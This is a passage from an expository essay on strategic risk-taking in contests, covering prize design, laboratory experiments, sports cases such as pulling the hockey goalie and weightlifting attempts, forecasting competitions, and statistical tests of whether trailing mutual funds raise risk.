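The average is 100 in every row. With one prize, most players lose nearly everything and a few finish with several times their stake. With nine prizes, most players finish slightly ahead, but they face a small chance of a steep loss.

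Gambling leads to large losses when the odds are slightly unfavorable. Suppose each player has a 45 percent chance of doubling the starting balance before going broke, instead of the 50 percent chance of a fair gamble. With a single prize, the ten players finish with about 76 on average. Paying nine equal prizes raises the average to more than 99. Seel and Strack concluded that a winner-take-all contest is a poor way for a firm to pay its managers, since a small negative trend can cause large losses. Players lose less when the odds are very bad, because they stop early.

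Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, studied the fair version in more detail. They found that Gaba and colleagues' sharp switch at one half comes from allowing only symmetric gambles. Once contestants can choose lopsided ones, they always take some risk and never the maximum, and the one-half mark separates gambles with a long upper tail from gambles with a long lower tail. Three changes to a contest reliably increase the spread:

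- Making the prize schedule more convex, so that the steps between prizes grow faster toward the top. This also lengthens the upper tail.
- Adding contestants without adding prizes.
- Moving prize money from a lower rank to a higher one while the last prize stays fixed.

The last condition is needed because raising the lowest prize can increase risk-taking. Suppose three contestants compete for prizes of 100, 10 and 0, and the organizer tries to reduce risk-taking by moving 10 from the first prize to the last. The prizes are now 90, 10 and 10. Coming last is no worse than coming second, so nobody has a reason to protect second place, and the highest result that anyone aims for rises from 2.7 to 3 times the average. Risk-taking depends on each prize's value above the lowest prize, which Fang and colleagues call its real gain.

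These models also weaken Hvide's conclusion about effort. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) lets contestants add any fair gamble to the output from their effort, as long as the total never falls below zero, and shows that allowing gambles can raise both effort and earnings. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, found that when contestants choose both effort and luck, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort for a wide variety of cost functions. The floor at zero helps explain the difference. In the fair stopping game with one prize, a player's best possible chance of winning is proportional to their stake. If effort supplies the stake, slacking lowers that chance, and gambling can't make up for it. In Hvide's model, by contrast, a worker can add luck without having anything to stake.

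The choice of model therefore depends on what limits the downside. Neither a fund's value nor an exam score can fall below zero, so the second group of models fits them better. Even in those models, more effort does not mean less gambling.

### What people did in the laboratory

In the "Grind or Gamble?" experiment by Andersson and colleagues, 237 subjects at the University of Copenhagen chose effort and spread separately. They played in groups of three, each firing an imaginary cannon, and the longest shot ranked first. They could pay to move the cannon forward, which raised the average distance, or to lengthen its barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely. They could buy from 0 to 30 units of either, at the same rising cost. Every prize scheme shared out 360 Danish crowns, worth about $61.

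A short calculation predicts who should buy spread. With three equal contestants, extra spread takes probability away from second place and gives half of it to first and half to last. It pays before costs only if the first and third prizes add up to more than twice the second prize. Winner-take-all passes this test. The two graded schemes come out exactly even and the single-loser scheme fails, so any cost of buying spread should rule it out in all three. (Gilpatric had made the general point in 2009: a separate, lower prize for coming last can tame the appetite for spread.)

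| Prizes (crowns) | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed | Spread, predicted | Spread, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |

Subjects bought significantly more spread under winner-take-all than under any other scheme, but the differences in spread were much smaller than the theory implied. Their effort under winner-take-all was not significantly higher than under the single-loser scheme or the steeper graded one. Subjects bought some spread even where it could only lose them money, and bought less of it as they gained experience. Those who did better on a test of reflective thinking also bought less, except under winner-take-all, where spread was worth buying.

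The subjects who bought the most spread also tended to put in the most effort, so an organizer who excluded these gamblers from a contest would lose some of its most productive people.

Fang and colleagues tested their predictions by having subjects draw the distribution they wanted on a screen, with the average held fixed. Subjects chose distributions with a long upper tail when prizes were convex and a long lower tail when prizes were concave. Adding contestants without adding prizes increased the spread. Multiplying contestants and prizes by the same factor did not widen the spread as predicted, although results did bunch around a few levels as expected. No statistically significant change was opposite to the predicted direction. The experiment provides better evidence about the shape of risk-taking than experiments in which subjects can choose only a variance.

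Other experiments suggest that people also gamble for reasons unrelated to the prizes. Embrey, Seel and Reiss ran a version of Seel and Strack's game in the laboratory for *Gambling in risk-taking contests* and saw excessive risk-taking even without contest pay, apparently because many subjects enjoyed the gamble. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. Subjects still took some, and they took more when there were more contestants or when they heard how the previous winner had done. A payoff calculation therefore predicts whether a change in prizes will raise or lower risk-taking better than it predicts how much risk people take to begin with.

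### Close rivals and the risk of a large loss

Some risks have a small possible gain and a large possible loss. For example, a lawyer who works faster finishes more but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models a tournament in which working faster raises a contestant's best possible score but increases the average loss from mistakes by the same amount. Speed then affects only how much risk the contestant takes, apart from a penalty for departing from their preferred pace.

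In a simple case of their model, adding rivals makes a gamble much more attractive without making it any safer. A contestant who works at pace s scores s minus a loss from mistakes. The loss follows an exponential distribution with mean s, so small losses are common, large ones are rare, and everyone's score averages zero. Against one rival at pace 1, doubling the pace raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. Against nine such rivals, it raises the chance from 10 to 43 percent. In both cases, the faster contestant falls more than 4 points below average 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent at pace 1.

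Gürtler and colleagues looked for the effect in biathlon, which combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. Skiing hard just before shooting makes athletes miss more often, and each miss adds distance or time to their race. The researchers measured risk-taking by the athletes' skiing time on the last section before the final round of shooting. Athletes skied this section faster when more competitors were close in front or behind, and when the nearest ones were closer. The pattern held after accounting for the athletes' attitudes to risk, as measured by a survey.

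Skiers aren't randomly assigned rivals, and those in a group can shelter behind one another, which makes them faster regardless of strategy. Still, the result fits the model and comes from professionals with a lot at stake. Gürtler and colleagues advise managers who want careful work to avoid bonuses and promotions based on relative performance, and to withhold information about how employees compare, even when the comparison doesn't affect anyone's pay.

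### Designing the contest

The best prize schedule depends on which result the organizer cares about. Nutz and Zhang showed that an organizer who cares about the top result should always give the whole prize to the winner, because a wider spread of results then helps the organizer. An organizer who cares about average performance does better with more equal prizes when the contestants face unfavorable gambles. In a contest of ten with fair gambles, paying equal prizes to the top seven produces the best result for the fifth-placed contestant.

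Organizers often want to pick the most able contestant, and a more selective contest may do this less well. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) shows that low standards and a small field reduce the incentive to gamble, which strengthens the link between ability and selection. Strategic risk-taking also limits how much an organizer gains by inviting more contestants.

The investment challenge of the M6 forecasting competition shows how much playing for rank can differ from investing well. For a year, 163 teams chose positions in 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds, revising them every four weeks. The organizers ranked teams by return divided by its variability and rewarded the top five overall and the top three in each quarter. Simply making a portfolio more volatile was therefore no help, but a team could still improve its chance of a prize by making its returns less correlated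 with the others'. About three-quarters of all positions were bets on rising prices, so a team could do this by betting on falling ones.

*M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) used a simulation to compare several strategies for one team competing against 162 teams that picked portfolios at random in the usual proportions.

| Strategy | Average score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio, like the rivals' | 2.96 | 0.6% |
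| Equal holding of every asset | 6.37 | 0.1% |
| Some real ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% |
| Portfolio chosen to come first | −6.78 | 1.9% |

The portfolio built to come first had the worst average score but the best chance of winning, along with an unusually high chance of finishing near the bottom. Holding everything equally, the safe, sensible choice, was the least likely to win. When Staněk instead resampled the prices and portfolios from the real competition, the rank-seeking strategy came first 5.9 percent of the time, about ten times as often as expected by chance.

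The real rankings had the same pattern. Of the 25 top-five places (five overall and five in each of the four quarters), 24 went to teams that made fewer bets on rising prices than the median team, and such teams were also common at the bottom. This doesn't prove that they were deliberately playing for rank, although a few successful entrants wrote that they had been. A statistical test found no evidence that the teams' expected scores differed (p = 0.926), so the organizers could learn very little from the ranking about who could invest well.

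Forecasting contests have the same problem in a purer form. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One example is the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Suppose ten forecasters all believe there is a 70 percent chance of rain. If all ten report 70 percent, they tie and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one reports 100 percent instead, that forecaster's expected score falls from 0.79 to 0.70, but their chance of winning the prize outright rises to 70 percent, because they win whenever it rains.

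Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proposed awarding the prize by a lottery whose odds depend on the scores. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The chance of winning now rises linearly with the forecaster's own score, so whatever maximizes the expected score also maximizes the chance of winning. In the rain example, exaggerating lowers that chance from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. But the outcome depends mostly on luck, and even a perfect forecaster among ten has at most a 20 percent chance. With many events, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for one point on each event and give the prize to whoever collects the most points. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100 percent as the number of events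 grows, and honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as learning about one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another.

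## Predicting what leaders and trailers do before a deadline

Once one contestant is ahead, a gamble that made no difference at the start can decide who wins. Suppose two contestants play two rounds for a single prize, which goes to the higher total score. In each round, each chooses a careful or a bold style. Scores in both styles follow a bell curve with the same average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the careful style and 15 for the bold one. After the first round, one contestant leads by 10 points.

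The trailer has to outscore the leader by more than 10 in the second round. The chance of doing so is

Φ(−10/√(a² + b²))

where a and b are the standard deviations of the trailer's and the leader's scores.

| Trailer's style | Leader's style | Trailer wins | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Bold | Careful | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| Careful | Bold | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| Bold | Bold | 31.9% | 68.1% |

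Extra spread in either side's score helps the trailer, so the trailer should play boldly and the leader carefully, whatever the other does. Against a careful leader, a bold style would give the trailer a slightly better chance than a careful one, even if it scored 12 points less on average.

If both contestants will play the second round this way, a first-round lead of x points gives a Φ(x/15.8) chance of the prize, and a deficit of x gives a 1 − Φ(x/15.8) chance. Contestants start the first round level, so each wins half the time whichever style they choose in that round, unlike in the second. An organizer who gave a separate prize for each round would make every round start level and remove the incentive to gamble that comes from being behind.

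### How much time is left

Bold play usually lowers a player's average score. Suppose it lowers the average by 3 points a round, the leader plays carefully throughout, and the trailer, still 10 points behind, must pick one style for all the remaining rounds.

| Rounds left | Careful | Bold, no cost | Bold, costing 3 points a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 26.4% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 37.6% | 24.3% |
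| 16 | 36.2% | 43.7% | 18.0% |

With one round left, a gamble that lowers the trailer's expected score more than doubles the chance of catching up. With four rounds left it barely helps, and with sixteen it halves the chance. Over many rounds, ordinary luck can close a 10-point gap, while the expected loss from gambling grows with each round. A trailer who can switch styles should play safe at first and gamble only if still behind near the end.

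Whether boldness helps a contestant depends on the expected final margin, which may differ from the current one. A strong contestant who is 10 points behind but gains 3 points a round on average can expect to be 2 ahead after four more rounds. If both contestants play carefully, the strong one has a 55.6 percent chance of winning, and switching to a bold style with the same average gain lowers it to 52.5 percent. With one round left, the same contestant expects to finish 7 behind, and boldness raises the chance of winning from 16 to 33 percent. Trailing favorites should therefore start gambling later than trailing underdogs.

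Leaders sometimes do better by copying the trailer's gamble than by playing safe. If the two bold scores had a correlation of 0.9, a leader who also played boldly would cut the trailer's chance of winning from 26.4 to 6.8 percent. The trailer would then prefer to play safe, and the leader would want to switch back to playing safe too, so being predictable would put either one at a disadvantage. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) showed that this correlation affects the risk strategies of both leaders and trailers, and their laboratory subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

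### Races that go on

Many contests have no final whistle. Two firms competing to develop better products earn money all along, and the one ahead earns more. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, modeled such a race between two players who can change the spread of their progress but not its average. Let x be how far ahead a player is and u(x) the reward that player earns per unit of time, which rises with x but stays between a floor and a ceiling. If V(x) is the value of all the player's future rewards, discounted at rate r, and the two players choose spreads s₁ and s₂, then

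r × V(x) = u(x) + ½ × (s₁² + s₂²) × V″(x)

A player gains from more spread wherever V is convex (V″ > 0). The equation makes V″ positive exactly when r × V(x) is larger than u(x), so a player gambles when the future looks better on average than the present. A player far ahead already earns close to the maximum, so any large change would be a decline, while a player far behind earns close to the minimum, so any large change would be an improvement. Cabral and Anderson proved that patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

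They also found a condition under which both firms gamble while the race is close. Suppose each firm earns 2 when they are level, but once one pulls away, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. The average of 10 and 0 is 5, which is more than 2, so both firms want the tie to end and choose the risky technology. A dominant firm then emerges quickly. If the level firms earned 5 each instead, neither would gain on average from breaking the tie.

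The theory is more settled for trailers than for leaders. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader of an endless race picks the safe technology and the trailer picks the risky one. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), where contestants can drop out, a trailer who stays in always takes the risky move, but the leader plays safe under some assumptions and takes the risk under others.

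*A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) models a contest with a deadline, in which one player wants the score difference to be positive when time runs out and the other wants it to be negative. In the simplest case, neither player has an average advantage and both can choose between the same two spreads. The trailer always takes the larger spread and the leader the smaller, so they swap whenever the lead changes. The total spread stays the same, so the leader's chance of winning depends only on the size of the lead and the time left.

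### When to replace the goalkeeper

An ice hockey team may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker at any moment. This is an unusually clear example of a gamble that is unfavorable on average, because the team becomes more likely to score but much more likely to concede. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) uses goals from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season to calculate when a losing team should make this substitution.

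| Chance of a goal in 10 seconds | Losing team scores | Opponent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper on the ice | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Goalkeeper replaced | 1.97% | 4.30% |

Pulling the goalie triples the losing team's scoring rate and multiplies its opponent's by more than six, so it always worsens the team's expected goal difference. But the league awards standings points for results, not goals. A win earns 2 points and a loss in normal time earns none. A tie at the end of normal time is worth about 1.5 points, because the teams then play overtime, where the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1.

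Let V₀, V₁ and V₂ be the points a team can expect when it is level, one goal down and two goals down, with 10 seconds fewer left to play. A team one goal down that keeps its goalkeeper can expect

0.9870 × V₁ + 0.0065 × V₀ + 0.0065 × V₂

and one that replaces him can expect

0.9373 × V₁ + 0.0197 × V₀ + 0.0430 × V₂

Subtracting the first from the second shows that replacing the goalkeeper is better when

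0.0132 × (V₀ − V₁) > 0.0365 × (V₁ − V₂)

In words, the gain from tying the game must be at least 2.8 times the loss from falling another goal behind. With 10 seconds left, tying gains 1.5 points and falling further behind loses nothing, so the choice is easy. Earlier in the game, a team one goal down still has a fair chance of a tie, and conceding would remove most of that chance. Asness and Brown worked backward from the final 10 seconds, using the values for each moment to calculate those for the moment before.

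By Asness and Brown's calculation, a team one goal down should replace its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left. A team two goals down should do it with 13 minutes left and, if it then scores, put the goalkeeper back until 6:10. A team three down should do it with 23:40 left, in the second of the game's three periods. A team four down should do it immediately, though Asness and Brown admit that this stretches their assumptions. The best timing is worth about 0.05 points a game compared with never replacing the goalkeeper, or about 4 points over an 82-game season. In 2015–16, four more points would have put two additional teams in the playoffs.

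Teams wait much longer than this. The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* cites an analysis by Meghan Hall, in which the average time left when NHL teams replaced the goalkeeper rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:37 in 2021. (One reason for the delay may be the blame a coach would face if it failed, which a later section takes up.)

The model treats both teams as average and scoring rates as constant. The rates with the goalkeeper off come from the moments that coaches chose, mostly very late in games, and they might be different with six minutes left. Asness and Brown found that if the extra attacker raised the scoring rate to only 1.48 percent instead of 1.97, the best time to pull the goalkeeper would be with about 4 minutes left. The exact time is therefore uncertain, but waiting until one minute was left, as coaches were doing, would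 be right only if the scoring rate were 60 percent lower than the one they measured.

The best time to pull the goalkeeper also depends on where the puck is. In *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, Zaman and Tan assumed that only the attacking team can score for the next 10 seconds, and that a coach who replaces the goalkeeper can't reverse the decision for a minute. A team one goal down should then pull its goalkeeper with 550 seconds left if play restarts near the opponent's goal, 330 seconds if it restarts in the middle, and only 10 seconds if it restarts near its own goal. Ten seconds without the risk of conceding can shift the best time by more than three and a half minutes because, near that time, acting now and waiting a little are worth almost the same. A coach therefore loses little by acting a minute early or late, but much more by waiting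 until the last minute.

For a hockey team, this gamble is good play, because the team gives up goals it doesn't need for standings points it does. In a sales contest, a salesperson who is behind in the last week may take the same kind of gamble, but the employer bears the loss, because it wants high total sales and doesn't care who wins.

### What weightlifters choose when they are behind

In most sports, observers see only the result, so they can't tell a bold attempt that failed from a poor performance. But weightlifters must announce each weight before they attempt it. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used this rule to measure risk-taking and performance separately. Their data cover 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

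Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and only the best successful attempt of each kind counts. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because the lift is more likely to fail but worth more if it succeeds. Better athletes rank higher and also lift more, so comparing leaders with trailers would confuse the effect of rank with that of ability. Genakos and Pagliero instead compared each athlete's choices at different stages of the same competition. This was possible because an athlete's best and worst interim ranks in a competition were 6.4 places apart on average.

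Athletes announced heavier weights the lower they ranked, down to sixth place. Below sixth, the announced weights fell, and from about seventeenth place down they were no different from the leader's. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would have in first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. (A simpler estimate, which doesn't correct for the effect of earlier choices on current rank, gives about 0.9 kg.) Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg raises the risk of failure by only about 2 points.

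The prizes help explain how announced weight varies with rank. The largest jumps between neighboring ranks are from first to second and from third to fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the distances were reversed.

A gamble helps less when the gap is very large, which may explain why risk-taking declines below sixth place even though the theory has those furthest behind taking the most risk. In the two-round example, bold play raises the trailer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points from 5 behind, 19 from 10 behind, 10 from 20 behind and 3 from 30 behind. A contestant with so little to gain may reasonably prefer to avoid embarrassment, save energy or post a respectable score. An overseer looking for last-minute gambling should therefore focus on people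 just below a prize rather than those at the bottom of the table.

Leaders chose lighter weights and still failed more often than their rank would suggest. For the same announced weight, an athlete in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the same athlete in first. Fatigue from earlier lifts explained very little of the difference. Success rates were also lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. Genakos and Pagliero attribute the leaders' failures to psychological pressure. This is plausible, but the data can't show it directly.

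### Pressure from above and below

Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, studied a much larger set of records from bench press competitions, which are mostly amateur events with no prize money. The largest group, lifters without supportive equipment, has almost 176,000 entries. Lifters get three attempts and have about a minute after each to declare the next weight, often before seeing what their nearest rivals do.

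A rival who declares a heavy weight before your next lift can't be reacting to how strong you turn out to be in that lift. The declaration is therefore closer to an outside shock than a rival's choices are in most sports, although Nishihata and Otani also have to assume that lifters can predict what the rival ranked just above them will attempt.

Lifters chose heavier weights when the rival just above was within reach, as the theory predicts. They also chose heavier weights when the rival just below threatened to pass them. This can fit the advice that leaders should play safe, because an ambitious lift is sometimes the best way to protect a lead. A successful lift stays on the record, so a failed later attempt can't lower a lifter's score. If the rival below has declared a weight above the leader's best, repeating a manageable weight doesn't protect the lead, and the leader's best defense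 is to declare slightly more than the rival.

Lifters defending their rank were slightly more likely to succeed in their lifts, while those trying to pass a higher-ranked rival were less likely to succeed, especially on the third attempt. Men raised their weights more in response to rivals than women did, and women's success rates fell more when they were trying to overtake someone. Experienced lifters reacted more strongly to the rival above. When Nishihata and Otani simulated competitions without pressure from rivals, many lifters chose lighter weights but succeeded less often, though some did better. So hiding the standings would make people more cautious on average without reliably improving their work.

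Evidence from team sports is mixed. Grund and Gürtler (2005) found that losing soccer teams were more likely to make a risky substitution, such as bringing on an attacker for a defender. Riskier tactics don't necessarily change the result, however. Berger and Pope (2011) reported that basketball teams slightly behind at half-time won more often than expected, but Teeselink and colleagues (2023) found no general effect of this kind in large samples from basketball, football and rugby. Kocher and colleagues (2012) likewise found no advantage for the team that kicks first in soccer penalty shoot-outs, although the second team is often trying to catch up. These null results don't rule out riskier play by trailing teams, but they count against the popular idea that being slightly behind helps a team win.

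### Standings in the laboratory

Experiments can show people a ranking without attaching any prize to it, which sport rarely allows. In the portfolio experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler, trailing participants favored long shots even when rank didn't affect their pay.

Schwerter (2024) showed subjects a peer's earnings, which were already fixed, instead of having them compete. Subjects who saw that the peer had earned more took more risk in their own choices. Since they had no opponent, the natural explanation is that they cared about their relative standing.

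People may also associate winning with boldness. Eriksen and Kvaloy ran contests in which subjects gambled even though the best strategy was to take no risk. They based their hypothesis on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Stories about winners are full of risks that paid off, and people who took the same risks and lost are harder to remember. The experiment tested whether competition causes excessive risk-taking, but not whether the availability heuristic is the reason.

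*Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) compares finance professionals and students on the same kind of investment task. When the professionals could see a ranking, those who were behind took more risk, even if rank had no effect on their pay. Students took more risk only when rank carried a money prize. A firm that takes rank out of its bonus formula but keeps circulating a league table may therefore remove only part of the incentive, particularly among people who have spent years being ranked.

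## Testing whether fund managers raise risk to climb the rankings

A mutual fund pools many investors' money in one portfolio, usually of shares or bonds. Economists have used mutual funds more than any other setting to test whether people who are behind take bigger gambles, because published rankings compare funds throughout the year, the yearly contest ends on a known date at the end of December, and outsiders can estimate each fund's risk from its prices. The findings have changed several times since 1996, mostly because of how researchers measured risk.

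### Why a high rank pays

An investment company usually charges a percentage of the assets in its funds, so it earns more when investors send it more money. Chevalier and Ellison's *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997) and Sirri and Tufano (1998) found that funds with the best returns in one year attract large inflows in the next, while funds with the worst returns lose comparatively little. The company's income is therefore convex in the fund's rank, like the payoff of the bonus and option contracts described earlier.

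Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found the same pattern in US stock funds from 1999 to 2022. Inflows rose most steeply with rank within the top fifth of funds, and the top 5 percent in each style grew by nearly 12 percent from new money over the following year. Suppose a $1 billion fund charges 1 percent a year and would attract no new money by finishing in the middle. A gamble gives it equal chances of finishing in the top group, where it grows by 12 percent, or near the bottom, where it shrinks by, say, 4 percent. On average, the gamble brings in $40 million and adds $400,000 a year to the company's fees.

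Published lists make some ranks worth more than others. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) found that funds with the top five-star rating from Morningstar, a research firm, receive much more new money than funds one category below. Kaniel and Parham (2017) found a similar advantage for funds that the *Wall Street Journal* listed as leaders of their category. Funds that just missed that list also deviated more from their category's average in the next period, apparently to get onto the list.

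Spiegel and Zhang (2013) disputed that flows respond convexly to rank, arguing that flows rise in a straight line with performance when the relationship is estimated properly. If they are right, a company gains nothing on average from a wider spread in its funds' ranks, and the main reason to expect managers to take more risk to attract inflows disappears.

The person who picks the investments may have a separate incentive. As the section on bonuses described, most portfolio managers can earn a bonus for beating a benchmark and face no penalty for falling short. In the research that Lee and colleagues cite, more than 98 percent of managers had some variable pay, and at funds that disclosed the ratio, the bonus could reach three times the base salary. The median manager was evaluated over three years, but when Lee and colleagues read the contracts, they found that more than 90 percent also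 tied a significant part of the bonus to a single year.

Managers also compete with colleagues. Kempf and Ruenzi (2008) found convex rewards and tournament behavior among managers within the same fund family, the group of funds run by one company. A high rank in the family can bring promotion, and a star fund can draw money to the family's other funds. A manager can be ahead of the benchmark, in the middle of the category and behind colleagues at the same time, so a test that uses the wrong comparison may miss a real response.

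### The test that started the argument

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991. They asked whether funds that were behind at mid-year raised their risk more than funds that were ahead. Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, later applied the method to British funds and set out the steps:

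1. Choose an interim date at the end of month M. Jans and Otten tried every month from April to August.
2. Compound each fund's monthly returns from January to month M. Call funds above the median winners and the rest losers.
3. Divide the standard deviation of each fund's returns after month M by the standard deviation up to month M. This is the risk adjustment ratio.
4. Divide the funds again according to whether their ratio is high or low, and count how many fall into each of the four combinations.
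5. If rank has nothing to do with later risk, each combination should hold about a quarter of the funds. A chi-square test measures whether the counts are further from a quarter than chance would explain.

Suppose that the test covers 200 funds and gives these counts:

| | High ratio | Low ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Losers | 60 | 40 |
| Winners | 40 | 60 |

Each cell should hold 50 funds if rank doesn't matter. The test statistic adds up the squared gap in each cell divided by the expected count:

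χ² = 4 × (60 − 50)²/50 = 8

For a table of this size, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so 8 is strong evidence of a link. If the split had been 54 to 46, the statistic would have been only 1.28.

A fund can have a high ratio without having raised its risk. In a year when markets calm down and most funds' ratios are near 0.8, a loser's ratio of 0.95 counts as high even though the fund's volatility fell. The test can show that losers and winners behaved differently, but not which group changed its behavior.

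Brown and colleagues found that mid-year losers tended to increase volatility more than mid-year winners. The effect grew stronger as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance. According to Jans and Otten, the effect appeared in 1986–1991 but not in 1980–1985. This timing fits the incentive, since a ranking matters more when investors move more money in response to it, but the result comes from a fairly short period.

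### Five monthly returns are not many

With an interim date at the end of July, the test estimates a fund's later risk from five monthly returns. If returns are independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from n returns is typically off by about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its true value. This error is about 35 percent for five monthly returns and about 7 percent for the roughly 105 daily returns in the same five months.

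Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns for 230 US funds from 1985 to 1995. In monthly data, losers seemed to raise their risk relative to winners, but in daily data the difference disappeared and, if anything, the winners raised their risk more.

Busse attributed the difference between the two results to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to predict the next. If consecutive daily returns have a correlation of 0.1, monthly volatility is about 9 percent higher than if they were independent. When this correlation changes during the year, and changes more for losers than for winners, the monthly figures show a shift in risk that managers did not choose.

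Daily data don't automatically solve the problem. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2005) examined the same difficulty in *Yet another look at mutual fund tournaments*, and Jans and Otten summarize earlier versions of that work as showing that monthly tests are more robust to autocorrelation. Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues (2009) report in *Mutual Fund Risk* that neither Busse nor Goriaev and colleagues could support the tournament result with daily or monthly returns after allowing for the biases.

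Goriaev and colleagues also pointed to the correlation between funds. The chi-square test treats funds as independent, but two funds that both hold large technology companies will often win, lose and become volatile together. If the 200 funds in the table carried only as much information as 50 independent funds, the same 60–40 split would give a statistic of 2 instead of 8 and would no longer be significant. The correlation does less harm if the funds' returns are independent of each other once their shared movements are removed.

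### How a rising market can imitate a tournament

Ranking funds by return also tends to sort them by risk. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, called this the sorting bias and showed that it can produce the tournament pattern even when no manager responds to rank.

A hypothetical sample contains 200 funds that normally move one-for-one with the market. In the first half of one year, 100 of them happen to hold riskier shares and move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market, while the other 100 move 0.8 percent. In the second half, all 200 return to normal. If the market rises 10 percent in the first half, the riskier funds gain 12 percent on average and the cautious ones 8 percent. Because stock-picking luck also affects returns, the winners might be 70 of the riskier funds and 30 of the cautious ones.

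| | High ratio | Low ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Losers | 70 | 30 |
| Winners | 30 | 70 |

Every riskier fund gets a low ratio because its volatility fell back to normal, and every cautious fund gets a high one. The statistic is 32, which looks like much stronger evidence than in the first table, although no manager looked at a ranking. If the market had fallen by 10 percent, most of the riskier funds would have been losers. The table would have been reversed, and a researcher might have concluded that managers who are ahead raise their risk.

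This explains why studies of different years could reach opposite conclusions with the same method. Schwarz corrected for the bias and still found that funds behind at mid-year raised their risk in the second half, whether the market had risen or fallen in the first half. That is the best support for Brown and colleagues' original claim. In *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests*, Karoui and Meier (2015) found a simpler correction that works about as well. They add the fund's first-half volatility to the regression that predicts the change in risk from mid-year rank, so that it compares leaders and trailers that started from similar levels of risk.

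### Could leaders be the gamblers?

Some theorists argued that a tournament should lead winners to raise their risk more than losers. *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments* (Taylor, 2003) models a tournament between two fund managers. The leader expects the trailer to gamble and takes risk as well to stay ahead. Neither manager wants to be predictable, so both choose partly at random, but the leader is more likely to gamble.

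Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, reached a similar result with a large number of funds. In their model, inflows grow at an increasing rate as a fund moves ahead of the industry average, and each manager can hold only a risky stock and a safe bond. Managers therefore want to finish as far from the average as possible, in either direction, and put everything into one of the two assets. A fund that has grown to 120 by mid-year can put 20 percent more money into the stock than a fund at 100, so the stock moves it further from the average. Leading funds buy the stock, and trailing funds can get further from the average by holding the bond.

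Basak and Makarov concluded that findings like Busse's don't count against a tournament. Their logic is right, but it creates a problem for the whole research program. If a tournament can make either leaders or trailers take more risk, simply comparing the two groups can neither confirm nor refute it. A useful test has to check something more specific, such as whether the response depends on the size of the lead, the distance from a prize or the manager's contract.

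*Termination Risk, Multiple Managers and Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Qiu, 2003) found that, in funds from 1992 to 1999, managers close behind the top funds had a stronger incentive to raise risk than those at the very top, who tended to lock in their position. The weightlifters similarly attempted more weight when a medal was just out of reach.

British data support the original claim, that losing funds raise risk more than winning ones, in some periods but not in others. Jans and Otten studied 422 UK stock funds from 1989 to 2003, including funds that had closed. Over the whole period, only one of their five interim dates gave a significant result, and it contradicted the claim, since winners at the end of May raised risk more than losers. Leaving out closed funds made almost no difference. Leaving out December, when managers sometimes tidy up their holdings before publishing them, also made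 almost no difference, except that August became significant too, in the same direction as May.

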